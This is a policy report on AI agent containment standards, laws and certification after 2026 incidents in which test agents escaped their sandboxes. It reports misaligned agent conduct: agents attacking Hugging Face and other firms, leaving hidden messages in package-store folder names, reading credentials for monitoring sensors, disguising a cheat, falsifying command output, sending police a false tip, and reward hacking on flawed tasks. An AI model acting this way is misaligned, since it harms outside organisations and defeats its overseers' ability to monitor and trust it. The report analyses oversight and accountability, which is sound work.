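The table compares the two companies' stated practices with the closest published text. "Practice" numbers refer to the October document from NIST, NSA and CISA.

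| Control | Stated practice | Closest published requirement | Force | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network access | OpenAI: no internet for high-risk workloads, except a cached service<br>Anthropic: no live internet in internal evaluations | Practice 1.5: an allowlist "where possible" and a monitored gateway | Voluntary advice | Neither company's August account names one |
| Credentials | OpenAI: no shared package-store credential<br>Anthropic: model keys stay outside the sandbox | ETSI EN 304 223: only the permissions a system needs | Firm wording in a voluntary standard | Neither names one |
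| Shared services | OpenAI: package store removed, other services isolated, restricted or replaced<br>Anthropic: some shared services retired | Practices 1.2 and 1.4: single-use infrastructure where possible, and restrictions on hidden channels | Voluntary advice | Neither names one |
| Monitoring | OpenAI: chain-of-thought monitors for capable models<br>Anthropic: a classifier that blocks escape attempts | Practices 3 and 4: watch for unexpected activity and check the monitors | Voluntary advice | Neither names one |
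| Authority to stop | OpenAI: pause after 30 minutes unless the alert is false<br>Anthropic: the classifier ends the task | OWASP's APTS: a kill switch | MUST at Tier 1, for penetration-testing platforms that claim conformance | Neither names one |
| Outside testing | OpenAI: METR and Redwood Research studied the July agents<br>Anthropic: transcripts shared with METR | Practice 2.4: work with independent auditors and evaluators | Voluntary advice | METR's report on OpenAI covers behaviour, not safeguards |
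| Reporting | OpenAI: clearer responsibility for telling affected parties<br>Anthropic: told the affected agencies and the White House | Practices 8 to 10: affected parties, government and the public | Voluntary advice, apart from any legal duties | Philadelphia police confirmed the false tip |

The last column is the weakest. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike, which helped validate OpenAI's main findings and identify improvements. But CrowdStrike's role was to assist OpenAI's lawyers, not to tell the public whether the new controls work. Both companies have since agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them.

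Anthropic's reviews of its own records are large but have the same limitation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a first scan of about 481 million transcripts that picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, which is reassuring. But Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search, so finding them is only weak evidence about how many unfamiliar incidents the search would miss.

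### Would OpenAI have failed an audit?

Suppose an auditor had checked OpenAI's test environment against the published requirements in July 2026 and again in December. Six failures contributed to the attack on Hugging Face.

| Failure | Texts in July | Texts in December | Clear enough to fail an audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents shared a credential that let them write to the package store | ETSI's rule on permissions and general advice on least privilege | Practice 1.1 as well | Yes |
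| The package store had its own internet connection | General advice on separating networks | Practices 1.4 and 1.5 | Doubtful |
| Some tasks had no known solution | No clear requirement | No clear requirement | No |
| No chain-of-thought monitor ran on the evaluation | General advice on monitoring | Practice 3 | Doubtful |
| The run continued after the alert on 27 June | General advice on incident response | Practices 1.6, 1.7 and 6 | Only if OpenAI's own policy required a stop |
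| Testing resumed on 7 July | General advice on recovery | Practice 7 | Only if OpenAI had no evidence of checking the repair |

The shared credential is the one clear failure. It let the agents write files when they only needed to download packages, which broke an ETSI rule that already existed in July. However, OpenAI had not promised to follow the ETSI standard, so an auditor's finding would not have been binding.

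OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads when it rebuilt Artifactory, but agents then found that they could create folders in the package store without logging in, and they wrote messages in the folder names. An auditor who checked only the credentials on 7 July would have passed a system that agents began using as a new message board the next day.

It is harder to judge whether the internet connection met the requirements. OpenAI could argue that the package store was an approved destination, that sandboxes had no direct access and that downloading packages was necessary, all of which would be consistent with an allowlist. Under Practice 1.4, operators should map and restrict unauthorised communication across their systems, so an auditor could object that OpenAI had missed a route. But the agents got out through previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI could reply that no map would have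 shown them. A rule that shared services must have no internet connection would settle the dispute.

Whether a laboratory meets a monitoring requirement is also open to dispute. OpenAI had a security tool monitoring its research network, and it raised the alarm on 27 June. A general requirement to monitor for unexpected activity would not clearly oblige the company to read agents' chains of thought as well.

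The October guidance would have helped most with the restart. Under Practice 7, organisations should verify and strengthen containment before they resume. OpenAI's log for 6 July records three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt package store. If OpenAI had offered these failures as proof that the repair worked, an auditor might have accepted them, but an agent got through just over 35 hours later. Practice 7 would have needed to specify a minimum test, such as several days of attempts by the same kind of agents that had broken the previous version.

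With the October guidance, the auditor could therefore have asked better questions but would have had few grounds for a firm verdict. Laboratories that want to improve can still use the guidance, since OpenAI could have followed any of these practices without first failing an audit.

### What laboratories do that no standard requires

Several of the new measures have no close equivalent in the government guidance or APTS. Anthropic's check that every task has a solution probably takes the least work. Nearly all the tasks discussed on the message board at OpenAI were ones no model had solved. A standard could require testers to show a working solution for each task, or to mark it as unsolved and watch those runs more closely. Banning impossible tasks outright would be a mistake, because they are also a good way to test whether a sandbox can contain an agent.

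OpenAI's 30-minute rule is another candidate. The time limits in APTS's implementation guide apply after someone gives the order to stop, whereas OpenAI's rule limits how long people may take to decide. Deciding was the bigger problem in June, when nobody gave the order. Thirty minutes may be the wrong figure, but an auditor could check it against the records of past alerts.

The largest difference is in training. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks, which a model can complete only by cheating, contributed to its incidents. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating, then ran it through simulated versions of the summer's incidents, with another AI model simulating the outside world. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several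 of Anthropic's public models.

This is evidence that training affects how strong a sandbox needs to be, although it comes from one company's simulations and a deliberately extreme case. The problem is not rare in practice. When Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in the spring, it flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

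A containment standard could reasonably leave out training, because containment should hold however the model behaves, and auditors can inspect a gateway much more easily than millions of training runs. But training can affect how often a model attacks a barrier, which in turn affects how often the barrier fails. A sensible compromise would be to require laboratories to disclose known training faults to whoever tests the sandbox. The tester would still give no credit for the model's good behaviour when judging the barrier.

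NIST could take up some of these ideas. It reports that its workshop in May drew more than 400 participants, and it is now exploring new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents.

### What the guidance requests and the laboratories have not promised

OpenAI's and Anthropic's August plans also omit some of the October practices, but the plans came out first, so the omissions don't mean the companies rejected those practices. Neither plan is organised around a published standard, which makes it difficult to compare the companies' promises with the guidance line by line.

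Neither plan commits the company to regular drills or to a channel through which victims can report an attack by its agents. Such a channel would be cheap and might have helped Hugging Face if it had suspected OpenAI's agents. OpenAI promises to isolate, restrict or replace shared services, but it does not promise single-use infrastructure, which would have stopped agents from leaving keys and messages for later agents.

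In its plan, OpenAI also calls for more logs and better monitoring but does not state that agents will have no access to the systems that store the logs. APTS requires this separation at Tier 2 and above. OpenAI has particular reason to adopt it, because on 19 July its agents read credentials for its security monitoring sensors.

A laboratory could close most of these gaps by publishing a table that lists, for each of the ten American practices, the control that meets it, the date the control took effect and who checked it. If the laboratory had decided that an allowlist or single-use system was not "possible", it could explain why. Outsiders could then see which parts of the guidance the laboratory had not followed, although this would not amount to certification.

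### Should agents that can hack be offline by default?

*Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* (Kervin, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 400 colleagues called in October for developers to cut hacking-capable models off from the internet by default. According to *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come, scientists warn* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026), their open letter recommends strong sandboxes in the short term, including airgapping (disconnecting a system from the internet). The signatories also want more safety research and an international body to standardise best practices. Among them are Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, who co-lead the research programme at the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

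The letter warns that without immediate changes, future incidents will be "far more damaging to our exposed critical infrastructure". That forecast is hard to test, but the proposed remedy, a properly disconnected test network, would have prevented the summer's incidents at Irregular and AISI. It would also have prevented OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face if staff had copied the packages onto the package store beforehand and disconnected that too. An offline rule is also easier to audit than an allowlist, because the auditor doesn't have to judge which connections are safe.

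Outside testers often find it impractical to disconnect a sandbox completely, because the most capable models run on their developers' servers. Anthropic's practices therefore permit one connection, to the model. A tester can restrict the sandbox further by running the harness outside it and passing only commands and results between the two. The harness then becomes the obvious target for an agent trying to escape, so it needs to be tested as carefully as the sandbox.

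The main objection to cutting off internet access is that some work needs it. Anthropic accepts that some evaluations may require internet access, and OpenAI gave its research environment web access because some tasks involved browsing. AISI had left access on for realism. An offline test could underestimate what criminals would achieve with the same model.

For laboratory tests, this objection justifies exceptions but not a different default. Testers can supply many tools and manuals as local copies and build dummy websites for an agent to browse. Anthropic notes that internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time of the incident but no longer is, which suggests that access was less essential than it had seemed. A tester who still needs a live connection could request it for one evaluation at a time, with a named person responsible for watching it.

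The objection is much stronger for products such as penetration-testing agents, because an offline rule would effectively ban them. Their operators have to rely on limiting individual actions and noticing quickly when something goes wrong. Ritika Verma of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, thinks the laboratories are weakest at detecting problems. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that they moved quickly to lock agents down after the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the agents can do. If Verma is right, an operator that wants an exception to the offline rule should first have to show that its monitoring catches planted violations and stops them in time.

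## What can make a containment requirement binding?

Most published texts on containment are advice, so a laboratory can ignore them without breaking any law. Advice can become binding if a law refers to it, a public buyer insists on it, a private contract includes it, an insurer makes cover depend on it, or a court uses it to decide whether someone took reasonable care. Lawmakers in three US states and the EU have gone furthest toward making containment requirements binding, but their laws would probably not have covered most of the incidents of summer 2026.

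### How voluntary standards gain force

The National Electrical Code shows how a law can make a standard binding by referring to it. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, writes the code, and most US states have adopted it in law or regulation. States usually adopt a particular edition and may keep it for years. An old edition is tolerable for wiring, but containment tests go out of date much faster than wiring rules.

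Public buyers can often move faster, because they only have to change their contracts. NIST's SP 800-171 sets out how organisations outside government should protect sensitive government information, and the US Defense Department requires contractors who hold such information to follow it. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had not met cybersecurity requirements in its defence and NASA contracts. A government that buys AI models could likewise require suppliers to follow the October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA. The requirement would have to cover suppliers' internal tests too, because OpenAI never intended to sell the research model that led the July attack.

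Private contracts can also make a containment requirement binding. A shop that accepts bank cards agrees, usually through its bank, to follow PCI DSS, a security standard from a council that the card companies founded. Similarly, an online retailer that hires a penetration-testing agent could write OWASP's APTS into the agreement. Anthropic already asks its outside testers to commit to its containment practices. But a contract usually protects only the parties to it. If the agent strays into the machines of the retailer's payment company, that company probably can't enforce the retailer's agreement.

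Insurers can refuse to pay if a customer lacks the security it claimed to have. In 2022 Travelers asked a US court to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, a manufacturer, alleging that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity in addition to a password). The company agreed to the cancellation. An insurer could also ask laboratories about their sandboxes, but it would struggle to set a price while laboratories don't publish how often agents escape. A laboratory rich enough to cover its own losses can also go without insurance.

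Finally, a standard can influence court cases. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company has a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. This gives companies a good reason to adopt a framework, though the law doesn't require it. A similar defence for containment would need a more precise text than the October practices. Otherwise, a laboratory could claim the defence by deciding that the harder measures were not "possible".

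### What three US states require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect the same day, but its most important duties start a year later. The Illinois governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), five days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

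All three laws apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at its accredited universities. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta presumably all qualify as large developers. Irregular presumably does not, and neither does a small vendor that builds a penetration-testing agent on someone else's model.

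| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| What large developers publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | The same, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that one occurred |
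| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |

The safety framework has to explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, protects its models' weights, responds to incidents and uses outside assessors. It must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The report on each new model is due by the time of release. Lending an unreleased model to an outside evaluator doesn't count as release, so a laboratory doesn't have to produce the report before a test like those at Irregular. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of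 catastrophic risk from internal use, but these summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

None of the laws requires a sandbox or any other specific containment control. They can make such a control binding mainly through the framework, because a large developer must comply with what it has written. If a company's framework promised that dangerous agents would have no internet connection during tests, a test with an open connection could bring a penalty even if the agent did nothing wrong. The framework must also describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, so a company could adopt the October practices in its framework and make them enforceable against itself.

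Companies have little reason to make strict containment promises. They choose what to promise, and can weaken a promise later if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A $1 million penalty is also small for a large developer, at most 0.2% of annual revenue. A company that promises nothing specific is less likely to be penalized than one that makes a strict promise and breaks it once.

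Federal advice could also gain legal force through the states' incident-reporting rules. All three states allow officials to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least roughly as strict as their own. A developer that then chooses to follow the federal text violates state law if it breaks that text. The October practices would probably need a firm reporting deadline to qualify, and Illinois would also require the federal text to mandate outside audits.

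### Would an escape from a laboratory count as an incident?

In principle, a failure inside a laboratory can count as a "critical safety incident". The reporting forms in California and New York must ask whether the incident involved internal use of a model. But the three laws share a definition of the term with a very high threshold.

Incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a single event that contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. An unsupervised cyberattack by a model can qualify only if it does harm on that scale. Nothing published about the attack on Hugging Face suggests that it caused that much harm.

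The fourth kind requires no injury or damage. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents are the best candidates, since they tried to disguise a cheat and some falsified command output. The exemption for tests might not apply, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. However, OpenAI could argue that none of this affected the logs its monitors used, or that cheating on a benchmark does not show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

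The other cases almost certainly fall outside the definition. AISI's agents deceived strangers on GitHub rather than the models' developers. At Irregular, Claude attacked real companies through a connection someone had left open, and did not need to subvert any monitoring.

An earlier version of the New York law came closer to covering containment. Its reportable incidents included a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls", according to the National Law Review. That wording describes OpenAI's package store well. The governor signed the amended law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It uses the narrower Californian definition instead. The change made it easier for companies to comply in both states, but it removed the wording most useful for containment four months before it would have been relevant.

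Even when an incident is reportable, the three laws do not require a company to tell whoever its agent attacked. Reports go to state officials, or to the police or another authority if lives are in danger. Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police after it found that Claude had sent them a false tip. That would have met California's deadline but missed the other two states' deadlines, though the tip would not have been a critical safety incident under any of the three laws.

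### The Illinois audits

A large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including access to people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. It is unclear which firms could meet these conditions.

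The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the law on frameworks, published reports and audits. The audit report must describe any material departures and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has given named senior staff the authority to carry out its framework. The auditor must have access to all material reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, although the developer may insist that the auditor reads it on site and copies nothing. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

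A compliance audit could reveal a good deal about containment. An auditor examining OpenAI's controls in June 2026 might have asked who could stop a run, and found that the on-call staff had little guidance. But the law does not require the auditor to attack a sandbox, only to audit compliance. A company whose framework promises only "appropriate isolation" could still pass with a leaky test network. An annual audit would also be too infrequent to cover each new model.

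California removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, from SB 53. A state Assembly analysis lists the removal among the changes meant to address opposition to the bill. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the American advocacy group ARI, objects that the state now has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The summer's events support this objection, since the public did not learn of Google's intrusions for months.

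### Europe's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act gives some standards a legal effect that the American laws do not. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard and, if it accepts the result, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. Under Article 40, authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A company may use another method, but must then show that it is good enough.

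The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so following a standard on keeping attackers out would not show that a company could contain an agent. The standards for the Act are running late, and ETSI's EN 304 223 gives no presumption under the Act unless the Commission publishes a reference to it for that purpose.

For the most capable general-purpose models, a code of practice fills part of the gap. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models and report serious incidents. The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

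The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess the risk of losing control of a model. Its security measures are mainly meant to protect the weights from thieves. They also treat the model as a possible insider threat, and include sandboxing to keep it from copying its own weights elsewhere. This protection is narrower than containment, since an agent can do serious harm without copying its weights, as happened in all the summer's known incidents.

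The code's incident rules are much broader than the American ones. Signatories must send an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, or within two days if it seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. A breach can count even if nobody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified if the Act applied to the models involved.

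That condition is a problem for tests before release. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to trials of a system for its intended purpose, so an accidental escape probably doesn't qualify. However, Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that stem from a model's development, and the code calls for them to assess risks throughout the model's life.

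On the most natural reading, the Act requires a company to manage the risks of developing a model that it later releases, but does not cover a model that is never released. Nearly all the agents in the July attack ran on the unreleased research model, so the Commission might have had to base any case on the few that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, a much stronger deterrent than the American penalties. The rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, have a separate timetable. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the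 latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress proposed several bills after the attack on Hugging Face, but none appears to have passed by December 2026. The earliest, the AI Kill Switch Act, came two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would make leading AI companies build a shutdown switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). The department could do so only in certain emergencies (Roll Call, 2026, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*). The switch might have helped little in July, because neither OpenAI nor the government knew whose agents were attacking Hugging Face.

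A House bill from Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, is closer to a containment requirement. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reports that it would create security standards for AI agents and require companies to follow them. The bill's value would depend on who wrote the standards and how often they revised them.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would instead make the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Companies could choose their own controls but would answer for the results. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Amy Klobuchar,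 a Democrat, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a broader AI safety bill in September, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

No presidential order appears to require containment either. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If Congress or the courts overrode those laws before Congress passed a federal replacement, the United States would lose the few binding duties it has.

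### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

On 9 November 2026 a group of governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Canada, Japan and the UK, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Canada's list has six governments, ten companies and four civil-society organisations, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. The declaration remains open to new signatories.

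In the most relevant promise, developers commit to fail-safe mechanisms for stopping model operations within their control, "including during training and internal use". This covers the period before release, which the AI Act largely leaves out, and would have applied to OpenAI's research model. But the text sets no time limit and doesn't require anyone to test the mechanism. OpenAI could already stop its agents in July, and the main problem was that staff didn't decide to.

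Other promises are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements. The signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about control incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They do agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which could eventually make containment tests easier to compare.

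The signatories commit to comply strictly, throughout a model's life, with safety standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise. If the UK or Canada recognised a containment standard, OpenAI and Anthropic would already have promised to follow it.

The declaration has no penalties, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says it lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, notes that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Google's and Meta's absence matters because both have had agents break into real organisations during tests. Still, a public promise can have some legal effect. California forbids developers to make materially misleading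 statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so a company that claimed to have a shutdown mechanism it didn't have could face a penalty.

### Does existing law already require containment?

Hacking is illegal, and companies often have to pay for damage they carelessly cause, which raises the question of whether laboratories need a new rule. Existing laws leave large gaps in liability, although the law professor Paul Ohm said at a Senate hearing on 30 September that they may offer some routes to it (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

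The main US law on computer intrusion, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies to someone who intentionally or knowingly accesses a computer without authorisation. Many of OpenAI's agents recognised that Hugging Face was out of scope, but an agent is not a legal person, and no OpenAI employee is known to have wanted the attack. Carelessness about a sandbox is not intent to break in, so a prosecutor would have to persuade a court to attribute the agents' knowledge to the company or show that its staff knew enough.

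This defence weakens with repetition, because a company that restarts agents it knows have attacked outsiders will find it harder to call the next attack unintended. A vendor of penetration-testing agents is also more exposed than a laboratory, because it intends its agent to break into computers. If the agent strays from the retailer's server to the payment company's, the argument will be about whether the vendor intended access to the second server.

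Negligence law doesn't require intent. A victim has to show that the company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused harm for which the law allows compensation. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI had weeks of warnings and still gave agents a shared credential they didn't need. OpenAI couldn't necessarily excuse itself by showing that other laboratories were no more careful. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. No law required radios, and most of the industry didn't supply them.

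A victim in such a case could now use the October practices as evidence of what a careful laboratory does. Their vague wording is less of a problem here than in certification, because a court judges what was reasonable in the circumstances. A laboratory that decided an allowlist was not "possible" would have to justify that decision to a judge or jury.

The type of harm may be a bigger obstacle, because courts in many US states don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles but had suffered no injury or property damage. Much of the cost of a computer intrusion is similar, such as paying staff and consultants to investigate and rebuild. Hugging Face might do better with a contract claim, because OpenAI was its customer and had presumably accepted its terms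 of service.

The legal consequences for OpenAI have so far been limited. Besides Alabama's subpoena, the company has faced demands for information from senators of both parties, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to the September hearing.

The advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) brought the most direct challenge on 29 September, when it sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". LASST may have trouble showing that it can sue, because the law gives that right to owners or lessees of the affected computers or data who suffer a loss.

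LASST is seeking a court order, rather than damages, that would bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. Under such an order, OpenAI could face contempt proceedings if another agent broke out, which would give it a strong reason to invest in containment. But the order would apply only to OpenAI, and the company would still decide which controls to use.

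## Who could certify containment?

Whether a containment rule comes from a law, a contract or a court order, someone has to decide if an operator meets it. A good certifier would be independent of the developer, have enough access to see what the developer's agents do, and have the skill to test a barrier against them. It would also need the power to stop a dangerous run, and should face consequences if it certifies a barrier that fails.

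No candidate does well on all five counts. The best arrangement is probably for private laboratories to test containment and a government body to approve the result. This would require a new law and more skilled testers than there are today.

| Candidate | Independence | Access | Skill | Power to stop a run | Liability if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None | Full | High | Yes | For harm to others, where the law allows a claim |
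| Private evaluator | Partial, since the company grants the access | Varies with each agreement | High on agents' behaviour, less proven on networks | None apparent | None apparent |
| Accredited certification body | Formal rules, but the client pays | Set by contract | Unproven for agents | Can only withdraw its certificate | Must have insurance or reserves |
| Government institute | Good, apart from political pressure | Mostly voluntary | High at AISI | None apparent | Hard to sue |
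| Private testing with government approval | Best | A law could require it | Depends on a few testers | A law could grant it | Mainly the tester's |

### Developers as their own certifiers

Self-declaration is normal for many products. In the EU, a toy maker that follows the official standards can usually declare its toys safe without an outside test. An AI developer can make a similar case for judging its own containment, because its engineers know the network, have full access to the model and can end a run at once. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, presents outside assessments as a way to confirm a company's own findings and supplement its expertise, which leaves the company as the main judge.

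A pause burdens the developer, while outsiders suffer much of the harm from an escape. OpenAI's staff let a run continue after the alert on 27 June and restarted testing on 7 July. An outsider might have made the same mistakes, but none was in a position to object.

Self-declaration also works best when a false claim soon comes to light, as when a badly made toy breaks in a customer's hands. Containment failures can be harder to notice or trace. Hugging Face could see that it was under attack but not whose agents were responsible, and two of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing. A developer's declaration is still a useful starting point because it gives someone else a definite claim to check.

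### What evaluators were allowed to see at OpenAI

The METR and Redwood inquiry into the July attack is the best evidence of what a private evaluator can do after an incident. The parties agreed the terms on 29 July. According to METR, its two investigators and their Redwood colleague spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. The original plan was for two days.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. They had seven questions to answer, one of which OpenAI had added. None covered the strength of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the planned repairs, which a certifier would most need to examine.

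For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI supplied a broader, overlapping set of 1,196 only for the last visit, in mid-August, after METR had pointed out that its data was incomplete. The broader set led METR to revise and expand its report significantly. If the inquiry had ended on schedule, the investigators would have based their conclusions on a much smaller sample.

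The investigators also couldn't query the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented METR from rerunning those agents to see what they would do under different conditions. For the same reason, a certifier couldn't test whether a repaired barrier would hold against them.

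OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad terms of the inquiry. It allowed METR to publish 30 extracts from the agents' chains of thought, while METR's private report contained more than 100. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

METR acknowledges that its investigators knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and they published findings that were awkward for OpenAI, including the falsified command output. But a certifier has to be able to fail a company without worrying that the company won't invite it back.

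### Anthropic's October terms and OpenAI's November terms

Both companies have since offered outside evaluators longer stays. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions but can require certain redactions.

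METR's first major assessment at Anthropic, which began in August, shows how much redactions can matter, although it examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not containment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

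METR could at least tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator can evidently contradict the company it reviews under such terms, although outsiders can't check all of its reasons.

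OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors, each with its own subject and conditions.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
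| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then probably a test of its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture bad behaviour | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff and any extra access |

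OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its own limits essential to the deal.

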